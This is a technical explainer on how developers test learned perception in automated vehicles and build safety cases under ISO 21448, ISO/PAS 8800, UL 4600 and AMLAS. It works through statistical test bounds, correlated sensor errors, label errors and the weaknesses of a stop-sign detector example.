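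A further difficulty is that crash counts measure the whole vehicle, not just perception. If the software misses a pedestrian who then stays on the pavement, the miss doesn't appear in the crash record.

### What ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 ask for

According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), ISO 21448 requires developers to evaluate the risk of known hazardous scenarios explicitly and to use statistics-based testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough.

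Clause 10 covers the known scenarios, with separate checks on sensing, planning and actuation before the integrated test. The text of these subclauses is not public, but the introduction to ISO's 2021 draft gives examples of verification, including test cases with high coverage of relevant scenarios, deliberate injection of potential triggering conditions, and tests that connect real software or hardware to a simulated road. For example, a team that suspects low sun causes missed detections would reproduce low sun in a test and count the objects missed.

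The draft's introduction names long-term vehicle tests and simulation as examples of validation for the unknown scenarios of Clause 11. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but does not give the number or probability of hazardous scenarios. Developers have to estimate both for their own vehicle. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) adds that they must later check the estimates against experience on the road. ISO evidently expects teams to look for ways to test less, since the draft has an annex section called "Considerations for reducing validation testing".

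ISO/PAS 8800 adds tests of the AI system in Clause 12. ISO's preview shows only the headings, which cover testing the AI component, integrating the AI system, virtual and physical testing, evaluating safety-related performance, and safety validation. In their study of hands-off driving, Abbaspour and colleagues explain that a team assesses the AI system's performance on its own and tests at both component and system level, including the software before and after the network. Both levels are necessary. In the wheelchair example, a network that detected the person in every second frame might pass a lenient component test, but the tracker would reject the person because it requires three detections in a row.

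ISO/PAS 8800, as quoted in the Qualcomm engineers' paper on datasets, defines verification as confirmation through "objective evidence" that specified requirements have been fulfilled. In the same paper, Abbaspour and colleagues write that validation should ensure that the AI system still meets its safety requirements once it is part of the larger system. A detector that finds 99.99% of labelled pedestrians on a workstation may therefore pass verification, then fail validation because the car's windscreen distorts the camera image.

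### Testing chosen scenarios

Most hours of ordinary driving contain nothing that challenges the car, so teams can save time by staging the difficult encounters. In the blocked-lane example, if each staged encounter took one minute, six million would take 100,000 hours, compared with 300 million hours on the road. The saving depends on the staged encounters resembling real ones in their mix of speeds, angles, vehicles and weather. To calculate the total risk, the team must also know how often each scenario occurs and include every important scenario in its list.

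Tests of this kind can quickly expose a poor system. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. The system showed 6 of the 14 driving skills they tested for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The tests also revealed previously unknown unsafe scenarios. At that crash rate, 3,300 miles would produce about ten crashes, which is more than enough to reject the system, but accepting a system that rarely crashes takes far more evidence.

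Simulated encounters cost less than real ones, but relying on them assumes that simulated sensor data resemble real data. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) concluded that real-world tests remain essential for perception because sensors interact with their surroundings in ways that are hard to simulate. Simulation is better suited to testing the planner, whose inputs are symbols rather than raw sensor data.

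One way around the problem is to deliberately degrade the sensor data and observe how the car behaves. Expósito Jiménez, Macher and colleagues (2024), in *Safety of the Intended Functionality Validation for Automated Driving Systems*, deleted all lidar points beyond a chosen distance, as fog or snow might, for a vehicle driving at up to 80 km/h. With 45 metres of visibility or more, the vehicle never collided. At 30 metres it collided in about two-thirds of cases, and at 20 and 15 metres it collided in all of them. They also added random points to the lidar data. At densities of 0.75% and above, the vehicle always behaved hazardously, but it collided only at 5.97%.

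These results describe what happens if visibility falls to a given distance. To calculate risk, Expósito Jiménez and colleagues multiplied them by the probability of each visibility level. The probabilities they used match the formula e⁻ᵏ for level *k*, so each level is about 2.7 times rarer than the one before. This gives 20 metres the highest risk, ahead of 15 metres, although the vehicle collided every time at both. A developer would have to replace the formula with weather records from the roads in question. If dense fog were ten times as common there, it would contribute ten times as much risk, even with the same vehicle.

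### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, a team simulates dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then corrects for the difference. Suppose a pedestrian crosses against low sun in one of 100,000 encounters. The team simulates 10,000 encounters, half of them with low sun, and the detector fails in 50 of those 5,000. Its failure rate in low sun is 1%. Multiplying by the real frequency of low sun gives one low-sun failure in 10 million encounters. Without importance sampling, the team would have to simulate about 500 million encounters to see 50 such failures.

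The correction depends on the one-in-100,000 figure being right. If low sun is three times as common, so are the failures it causes. The method also reveals little about conditions the team did not over-represent. Even if the detector passed all 5,000 ordinary encounters, the zero-failure bound would show only that the failure rate is below 6 in 10,000, a limit 6,000 times the rate the team calculated for low sun. The precise figure for low sun can therefore give false confidence about the total failure rate.

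*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* notes that triggering conditions generally depend on the scenario, and that ISO 21448 requires developers to account for this dependence if they argue that a scenario is rare. For instance, at certain times of year low sun coincides with the evening rush hour, when more pedestrians cross the road. Multiplying the average frequencies of low sun and crossing pedestrians would therefore underestimate how often they occur together.

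### Testing perception alone

A team can also test perception without driving the car. It records sensor data once, has people label the objects, and runs the software on the recordings. This is called open-loop testing because the software's output does not affect what happens next. Hoss and colleagues point out that a team can try different perception software on the same data.

Testing against a weaker requirement reduces the amount of testing most. In BMW's blocked-lane example, the whole car may miss one obstacle in two million, but each of its three sensor channels may miss one in about 2,450. About 7,350 encounters without a miss would show that a channel meets its requirement. The team then has to assume that the requirement for each channel was derived correctly. The derivation depends on assumptions about how the channels fail together and about the planner, such as how many missed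 frames it can safely tolerate (at most 19 for Czarnecki and Kuwajima's planner).

Recordings also can't show what the camera would have seen if the new software had made the car brake earlier, because the car would have been in a different position for the rest of the encounter.

### Reusing evidence after an update

Recorded data are particularly useful after an update, because a team can compare the old and new versions on the same encounters. Suppose the old version is known to miss fewer than one pedestrian in 10 million, and the new version finds every pedestrian that the old one found in a million recorded encounters. By the zero-failure bound, the update introduced fewer than three new misses per million encounters. Adding the old bound gives a limit of 3.1 misses per million. Almost all of the uncertainty now comes from the comparison rather than the old version's record.

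To claim more, the team has to argue that the update could not have made perception worse. That may be possible for a corrected line of code that affects only one function, but it is difficult for a retrained network because training can change every weight.

Evidence from before the test can help too. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list on system safety, objects that Kalra and Paddock ignored everything about a car except its mileage. The post argues that a more realistic question is how much safe driving adds to the confidence that careful engineering has already justified.

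Suppose a car's true failure rate is either 10⁻⁸ or 10⁻⁶ per hour. Engineers who are 90% confident of the lower rate can raise their confidence to 96% after a million failure-free hours. Engineers who start at 50% reach only 73% with the same evidence. According to the post, strong claims are still hard to prove, and the result depends heavily on the initial confidence. For a learned detector, that initial confidence is open to dispute because nobody can inspect the weights to see whether the design is sound.

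### Redundant channels and their shared errors

Redundancy seems to reduce testing the most. BMW's *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* gives an example in which three sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians in 1,000 encounters. Because such small counts are uncertain, the calculation uses miss probabilities of 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If at least two sensors must detect a pedestrian for the car to brake, and their errors are independent, the car fails to brake with a probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Without information about the individual sensors, a team would need about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate, or about 100 times as many encounters.

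A simpler case shows how much depends on independence. Suppose each of two channels misses one object in 10,000, and the car fails only if both miss the same object. For two channels with the same miss probability *p* and correlation ρ between their errors, the probability of a joint miss is:

*P*(both miss) = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

| Correlation ρ | Probability that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
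| 0.01 | 1.01 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.1 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 (always miss together) | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |

Even a correlation of 0.01 between the two channels' misses makes joint misses about 100 times as frequent as they would be if the channels failed independently. When one channel misses an object, the other misses it about 1% of the time instead of the usual 0.01%.

Fog can produce such a correlation. Suppose 1% of encounters take place in fog, each channel misses 1% of objects there, and neither misses anything in clear weather. Each then misses one object in 10,000 overall. If their errors within the fog are independent, the probability that both miss is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 10⁻⁶, compared with 10⁻⁸ if their errors were independent overall. Channels with different sensors and networks can therefore still have correlated errors, because they operate in the same weather.

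Component tests are unlikely to reveal this. A team can show that each channel misses fewer than one object in 10,000 by testing it on 30,000 objects without a miss. At a correlation of 0.01, a test of that size would contain an average of 0.03 joint misses, so the team would almost certainly see none. Showing directly that joint misses are rarer than one in a million would take three million objects, and showing that they are rarer than one in 100 million, as independence implies, would take 300 million. The team would then have tested the combined system as thoroughly as if it had no redundancy, so redundancy would not have reduced the amount of testing.

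Teams can reduce the work by studying conditions in which one channel often fails. If the camera missed 300 objects and the lidar found them all, the lidar misses fewer than 1% of such objects. But the 300 objects must be typical of the camera's misses in traffic. If most come from dark streets, where lidar works well, they give no information about fog. The BMW paper assumes independence only as a starting point and covers dependent performance in a later section.

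### Estimating conditions that nobody has seen

A team can apply the zero-failure bound to the unknown scenarios of Clause 11 by treating all unseen triggering conditions as a group. If a car drives 100,000 representative hours without a failure caused by a previously unseen triggering condition, the bound on the combined rate of such failures is 3 per 100,000 hours.

If some failures do occur, engineers can use them to estimate how often conditions they have not yet seen will cause failures. Suppose perception fails 40 times in 10,000 hours, and analysts trace the failures to 25 triggering conditions, 15 of which they saw only once. Conditions seen once suggest that similar ones remain unseen. The Good–Turing estimate divides the number of conditions seen once by the length of the test, which here gives 15 failures per 10,000 hours from unseen conditions. Even if the engineers repaired all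 25 known weaknesses perfectly, more than a third of the original failure rate would remain.

The estimate depends on how analysts group failures. If they count "low sun on a wet road" and "low sun on a dry road" as separate conditions, more conditions will appear only once and the estimate will rise. The estimate also assumes that future driving will resemble the test.

Adee and colleagues search for improbable scenes, which are another sign of missing conditions. If their model is right, about 100 of 10,000 scenes should fall below its 1% significance level by chance. If 160 do, they attribute the excess to a triggering condition missing from the model. The excess does not show how often that condition leads to hazardous behaviour.

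### Errors in the reference labels

Counting perception errors requires knowing what was actually on the road. Hoss and colleagues describe a reference system that observes the same scene as the perception software under test. They identified reference data, test criteria and the choice of scenarios as three parts of perception testing that researchers had not sufficiently solved. In many datasets, the reference consists of labels that people draw on the recorded images, and these labels can contain mistakes.

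Suppose a test includes a million pedestrians. The detector misses 100 of them, and the labellers overlook 1,000. If the detector finds 950 of the people the labellers overlooked, the test will count those detections as false positives. Both missed the other 50, perhaps because those people wore black on an unlit road. The test does not count them, so it reports 50 misses when there were 100.

Rechecking every disagreement between the detector and the labels would remove most of the false ghosts, but it would not find the 50 people that both missed, because there is no disagreement to check. The labeller is in effect another redundant channel, and its errors correlate with the detector's because both work from the same images. A useful reference needs information that the detector lacks, such as position data from a transmitter on a test pedestrian, or later frames in which the person walks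 under a street lamp.

Labelling rules can also hide errors. If the rules leave out people on skateboards, a detector that misses these people will appear correct, however large the test is.

### Rare classes, unusual conditions and drift

Some kinds of road user are so rare that even a large dataset contains few of them. The invented training set in the wheelchair example had 12 wheelchair users among 100,000 pedestrians. If a test set had the same proportions and the detector found all 12, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate for wheelchair users would still be 22%. To show a miss rate below one in 10,000, the team would need 30,000 wheelchair users. At this frequency, that means collecting data on 250 million pedestrians, so the team would have to seek out wheelchair users instead.

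A detector that misses a wheelchair user in one video frame tends to miss them in the next, so 300 successive frames of the same person count as little more than one trial for the zero-failure bound.

Test data must also represent the whole ODD, because an average can hide poor performance in one condition. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a study by Abdel-Aty and Ding that compared 2,100 crashes of automated and driver-assistance vehicles with 35,113 crashes of human-driven ones. The automated and assisted vehicles were less likely to crash in most matched scenarios, but their crashes were 5.25 times as frequent as those of human-driven vehicles at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as frequent while turning. The study combines several levels of automation and does not show that perception caused the difference, but it is a good reason to report results separately for each lighting condition.

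Where the miles are driven also matters. In Waymo's comparison, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a million miles is a different test in each city. Waymo adds that its current cities have no appreciable snowfall, so its mileage provides almost no evidence about driving in snow. The published comparison also leaves out motorways.

Finally, traffic changes after the test. Suppose electric scooters make up 0.1% of road users when a team tests its detector. The detector misses 1% of scooter riders and one in 100,000 of everyone else, which gives two misses per 100,000 road users overall. If scooters later make up 1% of road users, the overall rate rises to 11 per 100,000 with the same software, so the original result, though accurate for the earlier traffic, no longer holds.

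### What a test result supports about one symbol

With enough good data, a team can support the claim, for example, that the detector misses fewer than one in 10,000 pedestrians, with 95% confidence, in traffic like that of the test and as judged by the test's labels. This is useful for calculating risk over a whole fleet. But it describes performance over many detections and does not establish whether the object list the planner must act on now is correct.

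The reliability of a particular object list depends on where the car is. Suppose a detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000, and its latest list shows a clear path. On a road where a pedestrian is in the path at one moment in 10,000, the chance that the list has omitted one is about one in 10 million. Outside a school at closing time, a pedestrian may be in the path at one moment in ten, and the chance is then about one in 10,000. A list showing a clear path is therefore about 1,000 times more likely to be wrong outside the school, even though the planner receives the same list in both places and the detector's published miss rate is the same.

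Engineers could divide the test data further by place, time, weather and type of pedestrian, and calculate a miss rate for each group. Smaller groups match the car's current situation more closely but contain fewer test cases, so the upper bounds on their miss rates are looser. No group will consist only of the scene in front of the car, however finely engineers divide the data. Even a test with no misses leaves an upper bound above zero. Statistics can therefore bound how often perception outputs are wrong, but cannot establish that a given output is right.

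## What must a safety case say about a learned detector?

A safety case for a learned detector must show that the detector's requirements follow from what the vehicle needs, that data, training and tests support the claim that it meets them, and that the claim still holds once the detector is in the vehicle. Test statistics cover only part of this, because the case must also show that the test conditions resembled those on the road and that the tests counted the dangerous errors. UL 4600 provides criteria for judging such an argument, and AMLAS, from the University of York, is a method for building one.

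### What UL 4600 asks of a developer

Under UL 4600, assessors check whether the safety case is reasonably complete and well formed, according to UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020). They do not assess the vehicle itself. The standard prescribes no overall design process. Nat Beuse, who joined its committee as head of safety at Uber ATG, says in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, "You can't pick up UL 4600 and design a vehicle to it." The standard does require a few specific work products, such as a log of hazards, but a team may look for hazards by any reasonable method.

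Each clause of UL 4600 states a requirement, followed by "prompt elements" that the developer must consider. A vehicle need not provide full service in every listed situation, but the developer must argue that the risk is acceptable despite each prompt (UL, 2023). One situation in scope is a crowd in the street at a fire, among hoses, burning debris and failed traffic signals. A robotaxi company could exclude such scenes from its ODD, but it would then have to argue that the exclusion creates no unacceptable risk.

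In UL 4600's example, a developer excludes snow from the ODD, but the safety case must still cover it because unforecast snow can start during a journey. The developer argues that the car can stop safely in its lane despite the snow and, with evidence, that snow is so rare in the chosen city that occasional stops in the lane add an acceptable risk. Even a detector not intended for use in snow therefore needs some evidence about snow, because the car has to notice the snow and avoid hitting anyone while it stops.

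The prompts partly make up for the limits of expert searches, since a team can't leave out a listed topic merely because nobody thought of it. But UL describes the lists as non-exhaustive and expects teams to add their own items. A team that works through every prompt can still overlook a hazard specific to its own sensors or streets.

UL 4600 also leaves the developer to decide what counts as safe. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that the standard defines "safe" as having an acceptable remaining risk "as defined by the safety case". Two companies with identical detectors could therefore set different limits on acceptable risk and both conform.

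The acceptable risk applies to the whole item, meaning the vehicle and everything that supports its safety, and UL 4600 highly recommends adding the individual risks together. Suppose a perception team finds 300 weaknesses and argues that each is negligible because it would cause only one severe injury or death per billion hours. Together they would cause 300 per billion hours, twice the human rate in BMW's hypothetical traffic-jam statistics.

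### Sensor data, training data and categories

UL 4600's scope includes inaccurate, incomplete or misleading sensor data, and biased data of any kind, including a network's training data. It also includes imprecise simulation models and changes in object types over the vehicle's life. A team that trains its detector on too few wheelchair users, or tests it with simulated rain, must therefore address those choices in the safety case.

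Section 8 contains the detailed requirements on sensors and object tracking. UL revised both sets in the 2022 second edition. The voting draft that UL (2019) released for personal use is largely identical to the first edition, so it is an unreliable guide to the requirements' current wording.

An argument about perceptual symbols has to justify two choices. The first is the perception ontology, the set of categories that perception must recognise. In the Tempe crash, a woman pushing a bicycle fitted two of Uber ATG's categories, and the catch-all "other" didn't help because the software treated objects in that category as stationary. A safety case has to show that the categories cover everything on the road and justify how the planner treats each one.

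The second choice is how the software maps sensor data to the categories. A reviewer can ask where an electric scooter belongs in the list of categories, but nobody can tell from a network's weights whether it will recognise one, so the evidence for the mapping comes mainly from tests. The developer has to explain why success on the tested scooters supports a claim about scooters that weren't tested. UL 4600 sets no required accuracy for the mapping, so the developer also has to derive that figure from their own analysis.

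### Writing an argument down

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) presents AMLAS as the first methodology for assuring machine learning in autonomous systems. AMLAS has six stages, each with a template that the team fills in with its own documents and results. Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument in the wrong setting can be dangerous, so the templates leave blanks for the particulars of each system.

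The templates use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a way of drawing an argument as a diagram. A "goal" is a claim, such as "the detector finds stop signs reliably enough on UK roads". A "strategy" describes how smaller claims support the goal, and a "solution" is the evidence at the bottom, such as a test report. Other boxes record the context, the assumptions and the reasons for choosing a strategy.

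A GSN diagram can look tidy and still contain a weak connection, so authors can mark a place in the diagram as an "assurance claim point" and attach a separate argument for why a reader should trust it. That argument may concern an assumption (the camera is clean), an inference (a good test score implies few missed signs) or the evidence (the test labels are right).

The AMLAS paper's worked example is the stop-sign detector that Hawkins also used for ISO/PAS 8800. The example's main claims and evidence are as follows.

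| Stage | Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The detector meets its allocated safety requirements in the defined environment | Vehicle safety analysis, descriptions of the system and its surroundings |
| Requirements | The machine-learning requirements express those safety requirements | Expert review or simulation |
| Data | The data are sufficient for training and verification | Data log, checks of relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance |
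| Learning | The team developed the model adequately | Development log, internal test results |
| Verification | The model meets its requirements on data it has not seen | Tests on separate data, formal verification where feasible |
| Deployment | The model still meets its requirements in the vehicle | Integration tests |

### From missed signs to a test score

To set the requirements, engineers first decide how many stop signs the car may miss over a given distance, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. They then divide this by the number of signs the car will pass in that distance. If it may miss one sign in 100,000 miles and passes 50,000 signs in that distance, it may miss one sign in 50,000. The miss rate allowed for a single image then depends on the frame rate and the planner's rules.

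The example detector must find stop signs in 95% of frames within 80 metres, report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. The paper does not show the calculation behind these figures, and the 1% limit looks lenient. At 30 frames per second, it allows a false sign about every three seconds. Even if the planner ignored a sign until it had appeared in three successive frames, and the errors were independent, the planner would still accept a false sign about once in nine hours. But a detector that mistakes a red advertising board for a stop sign in one frame will probably do so in the next, so false signs could be much more frequent.

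Hawkins's version of the requirement is ambiguous. Where no stop sign exists, the detector "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This presumably means that it must report no stop sign in more than 99% of frames, but a reader could also take it to allow false detections in up to 99% of them.

The team then translates all three requirements into a single score, a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90. Precision is the share of reported signs that are real, and recall is the share of real signs that the detector reports. Average precision combines the two over all settings of the detector's confidence threshold. A detection counts as correct only if its box overlaps the true one enough. The mean normally covers several object classes, but here it covers only stop signs.

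This translation is the weakest step in the example. A detector that finds 90% of stop signs with no false alarms, but misses the other 10% at every threshold, scores 0.90. It passes the machine-learning requirement but fails the safety requirement of 95%.

The position requirement has a similar problem. Paterson and colleagues propose showing that any overlap poor enough to fail the mAP requirement also violates the 1.2-metre limit on position error. The safety argument needs the reverse, that any position error above 1.2 metres makes the detector fail the mAP requirement. Otherwise a detector can meet the mAP requirement and still misplace signs by more than 1.2 metres.

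Such errors arise easily at long range. With a camera whose focal length is 1,000 pixels, a sign 0.75 metres tall and 80 metres away is about nine pixels tall in the image. A box one pixel too tall and too wide still overlaps the true box by 82%, but software that calculated distance from the box's height would place the sign almost 8 metres too close.

A team could avoid both difficulties by testing the three safety requirements directly and using mAP only to compare models. The paper comes closer to this later, when it suggests plotting the candidate models by their missed and false detections.

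### Whether the data resemble the road

In the data argument, data are sufficient if they resemble what the car will encounter (relevance), cover the listed conditions (completeness), have correct labels (accuracy) and contain enough examples of every class (balance). A report has to explain why data that meet these requirements should produce a safe model.

Relevance matters most in this example because the images come from Germany and the car will drive in the UK. The team removed irrelevant signs and argued that the German camera was comparable to its own, with the same resolution. But a network can learn where in the picture to expect a sign, and roadside signs usually stand to the driver's right in Germany, where traffic keeps right, and to the driver's left in the UK.

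The requirement that images be "sufficiently representative" could cover this difference, but the supporting evidence concerns only the camera. A reviewer who knew both countries' roads might notice this, and a team could test for it with little effort by comparing the detector's results for signs on each side of the image.

### Choosing one model from many

Training is partly random, so the team trains many candidate models and keeps those that pass an internal test. It then picks the one with the best balance between missed signs and false detections. The team records its choices and reasons in a development log, so that a reviewer can see that it considered alternatives. The reviewer can judge whether the team chose well only from the test results.

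Picking the best of many candidates makes the internal result too optimistic. Suppose 50 models each find 94% of stop signs, just short of the requirement, and the team tests them on 400 images. Chance moves each score by about a percentage point either way. If the chance errors were independent, the best of the 50 would appear to find almost 97%. The models share the same test images, so the effect would be smaller, but the best model's score would still be too high. This is why AMLAS requires a further set of verification data that the developers have not used. Hawkins adds that people outside the development team should create it.

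### What verification shows, and the case of fog

Verification data need not be balanced or complete. Paterson and colleagues recommend an "adversarial mindset", in which the people who gather the data look for realistic cases likely to make the model fail. The team in the example adds combinations that human drivers find hard, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light.

A hard test reveals more weaknesses, but its score no longer estimates performance on the road. For example, a detector required to find 95% of signs might find 99% in clear weather and 85% in fog. If half the verification images show fog, it scores 92% and fails. On roads with fog 2% of the time, it would find 98.7% of signs. The safety case has to state whether the 95% applies on average over road conditions or in each condition, since this detector meets the requirement on average but not in fog.

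The team also uses DeepCert, which combines tests with formal verification, a mathematical proof about the network. For a given image, it can prove that no amount of simulated haze below a certain level changes the network's classification, even at levels no one tested. But the proof applies only to the images in the verification set and to haze as the engineers modelled it. Paterson and colleagues add that these methods do not yet scale to many of the large networks used in industry.

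In the example, the chosen model keeps its score above 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. The robustness requirement uses the terms "low", "medium" and "high" fog, so the team has to say which of these 0.5 represents. Suppose it means an equal mix of the clear image and a uniform grey, which halves the image's contrast. In real fog, contrast falls exponentially with distance, and visibility is commonly defined as the distance at which only 5% of it remains. A sign 80 metres away then loses half its contrast when visibility is about 350 metres. If visibility is 100 metres, the sign keeps only 9% of its contrast at 80 metres, and the car has to be within 23 metres to see it at half contrast. Even with hard braking, a car at 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to stop, which leaves almost no time to react.

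On this reading, the result covers only fairly thin fog. That may be enough for a car that stays parked in thick fog, but then the safety case needs a further argument that the car can measure how thick the fog is.

### After installation

A stop sign can fail to reach the planner even when the detector meets all its requirements. In the architecture that both papers use, detections go into an object database with limited capacity, so the software has to merge some objects and discard others. If it merges a stop sign with the signpost next to it, or drops the sign to make room on a crowded street, perception as a whole has failed even though the detector worked. The deployment argument therefore has to cover the path from the detector to the object database, preferably with tests in busy scenes.

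Software that runs before the detector also matters to the safety case. Hawkins describes a pre-processing step that can reject images that are too dark, too noisy or from a damaged camera, and can prompt the vehicle to enter a safe state. This supports the safety claim for the detector by keeping out images unlike those in its tests. It also shifts some of the risk, since a car that rejects too many images may keep stopping in traffic. Reporting results only on accepted images would make the detector look better without showing that the car is safer.

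### Connecting the detector to the vehicle

AMLAS assumes that the vehicle's safety process has correctly identified what the detector must do. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, argue that earlier safety cases were weakest in justifying this assumption. They take two sample claims from the templates in Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues' *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021). One is that a vehicle averages at most 89 crashes per million miles, and the other is that its detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of images containing them. The templates don't show how the detection rate affects the crash rate.

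Salay and colleagues propose an argument linking the two levels. Its top claim is that the probability of a crash caused by a perception error stays within a set limit, assuming every other part of the vehicle works as designed. The argument divides this limit among "hazardous misperception patterns". Each pattern pairs a driving situation with the sequences of perception errors that would cause a crash in it. These patterns resemble the hazardous error patterns that Czarnecki and Kuwajima, two of Salay's co-authors, later used to derive a limit on missed detections.

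For example, a car waiting to turn across oncoming traffic could pull out into the path of another vehicle because the detector misses that vehicle or misjudges its position or speed. Suppose engineers allow one crash from this situation per 100 million hours of driving, the situation arises twice an hour, and half of such mistakes end in a crash. The dangerous sequence of errors may then occur in at most one in 100 million of these turns. Engineers break this limit down by conditions that affect perception, such as glare, and then into error rates that they can measure in individual frames.

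This structure follows a suggestion by the computer scientist John Rushby that every step inside the argument should be deductive, so the conclusion must be true if the smaller claims are. Generalising from evidence, which always involves some doubt, should happen only at the bottom of the argument, where test results support individual claims. In the AMLAS example, the step from mAP to the three safety requirements would fail this standard, because a detector can have an acceptable score and still violate the requirements.

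A deductive argument is easier to check, but it still depends on its premises. One premise here is that the listed patterns include every sequence of errors that could cause a crash. Nobody can prove this by arithmetic, so the problem of unknown triggering conditions remains, now as the question of whether the list is complete. The structure does make some changes easier. If the team replaces the detector but not the planner, it can keep the upper part of the argument and measure the new error rates.

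### How ISO/PAS 8800 structures the argument

ISO/PAS 8800 covers assurance arguments in Clause 8 and gives an example structure in Annex B, but only the headings of both are public. Based on its headings, Clause 8 covers the context of the argument, categories of evidence, the role of numerical targets and qualitative arguments, and how to evaluate the finished argument. Annex B, like the annex on design measures, is only informative.

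Hawkins's use case gives a fuller picture of an argument under ISO/PAS 8800. The argument has five fragments, which match the first five stages of AMLAS, from the detector's scope to its verification. Hawkins also co-wrote the AMLAS paper, so this match is not independent support for either.

ISO/PAS 8800 has stricter test requirements than UL 4600. Every test case for an AI component must have pass/fail criteria, though the team chooses the criteria. The team must also provide evidence to support confidence that the system has no unintended functions or properties. For the stop-sign detector, this might mean checking that it doesn't react to a stop sign printed on a lorry or reflected in a shop window. Engineers can test for the unintended behaviours they think of, but a network has no list of functions they could check to rule out others.

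The public headings also include continual, periodic re-evaluation of the argument after release. This matters for perception because the argument can become false without any change to the software. For example, if a city starts using a new design of temporary stop sign, the claim that the data are relevant becomes weaker.

### Numerical targets and qualitative claims

A number in a safety case depends on claims that are not numerical. A 95% confidence level on a test result does not show that the labels are right, that the test images represent the road or that the target follows from the vehicle's needs.

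Suppose a reviewer is 95% sure of each of five steps in the argument: requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. If every step is necessary, the doubts can add up to 25%, so the reviewer is guaranteed only 75% confidence in the conclusion. To guarantee 99% confidence, the reviewer would need to be 99.8% sure of each step.

Doubt about a safety case's argument can also affect the expected failure rate more than the claimed rate does. For example, a safety case might claim one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, but a reviewer might think there is a 1% chance that the argument contains a serious mistake and the car would fail once in 10,000 hours. The expected rate is then about one failure in a million hours, 100 times the claimed rate. More testing to refine the claimed rate would hardly change the expected rate, while finding and correcting the mistake would lower it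 substantially.

Researchers have developed ways to calculate confidence in a whole argument, for example with Bayesian networks. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (2026) examines how well these methods scale to larger arguments. The calculations can expose a step that needs more evidence, but their inputs are mostly judgements. No one has a record of how often the data claims in similar arguments proved true, so a result such as "93% confident" looks more precise than the judgements behind it.

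A safety case with no numbers is also weak, because a claim such as "the detector performs well in rain" could describe a detector that misses one sign in 20 or one in 20,000. A reviewer needs the miss rate to decide whether the detector is good enough for the vehicle, and the qualitative argument to decide whether to believe that rate.

### Making doubts explicit

Another way to assess an argument is to look for reasons it might be wrong, which safety engineers call "defeaters". A defeater may cast doubt on the claim itself or on the step from evidence to claim. For example, a failed rain test would cast doubt on the claim that the stop-sign detector works in rain. Discovering that one AI program generated the rain in both the training and the verification images would weaken the evidence for that claim without showing that the claim is false.

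Bloomfield and colleagues wrote their templates for Dstl, the British defence research laboratory. The templates cover a learned sensor, a monitor that guards it and changes to the system over time, and include general forms for defeaters and for confidence in evidence. Defeaters are also central to Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's approach to building and assessing safety arguments. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, the 2025 paper that criticised how ISO/PAS 8800 treats systems that keep learning, builds on Assurance 2.0.

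For the stop-sign detector, a reviewer could write down at least four defeaters:

- The detector may expect signs on the right-hand side of the image.
- A detector can reach the required mAP while never finding one sign in ten.
- Simulated rain may lack the distortions of water on a real lens.
- The object database may discard a sign that the detector found.

The team can answer the first doubt by comparing results for each side of the image and the second by measuring missed signs directly. The third needs images taken in real rain. The fourth requires work outside the detector team, so without a written record nobody might take responsibility for it. If the team can't remove a doubt, it can change the design or restrict where the car drives. Otherwise it has to state the doubt and argue that the remaining risk is tolerable.

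Some methods measure confidence in a claim by the share of identified doubts, or defeaters, that a team has eliminated. A team that has answered nine of ten reports a confidence of nine out of ten. This does not mean the claim has a 90% probability of being true, because the remaining doubt may be the one that matters, and a team can improve its score by adding trivial doubts that it can easily answer. The score also leaves out doubts that nobody has raised. Defeaters are therefore most useful as a list of work to do.

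### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

Critics object that a safety case starts from its conclusion. Its writers set out to show that the vehicle is safe, so they tend to look for supporting evidence and to read unclear results favourably. This could happen with the AMLAS templates, whose goals are positive statements, such as "the data are sufficient", each with a place for the document that will support it. A team under pressure to release a car could treat the templates as forms to complete.

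Supporters of safety cases can reply that developers want their product to succeed whether or not they write an argument. Without a written argument, the bias remains, but reviewers can't see which assumption it affected or challenge it.

The methods also offer some protection. UL 4600's prompts raise topics that a developer might prefer to avoid. AMLAS separates verification from development and sends a model that fails its internal test back for more work. Explicit defeaters give people a reason to look for faults. These measures help only if someone has the knowledge and freedom to press an objection. An author who chooses the defeaters can choose weak ones, and an independent assessor who checks only that the case is complete may accept the answers to them.

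The fog result shows how bias could enter without anybody hiding evidence. Paterson and colleagues write that if 0.5 exceeds the haze expected in normal operation, the team may argue that the detector meets its robustness requirement. The people who want this claim to succeed may also decide what counts as normal, and if they see the result first, they can define normal fog as anything thinner than 0.5. They could prevent this by stating the worst fog the car must handle, in metres of visibility, before anyone runs the test.

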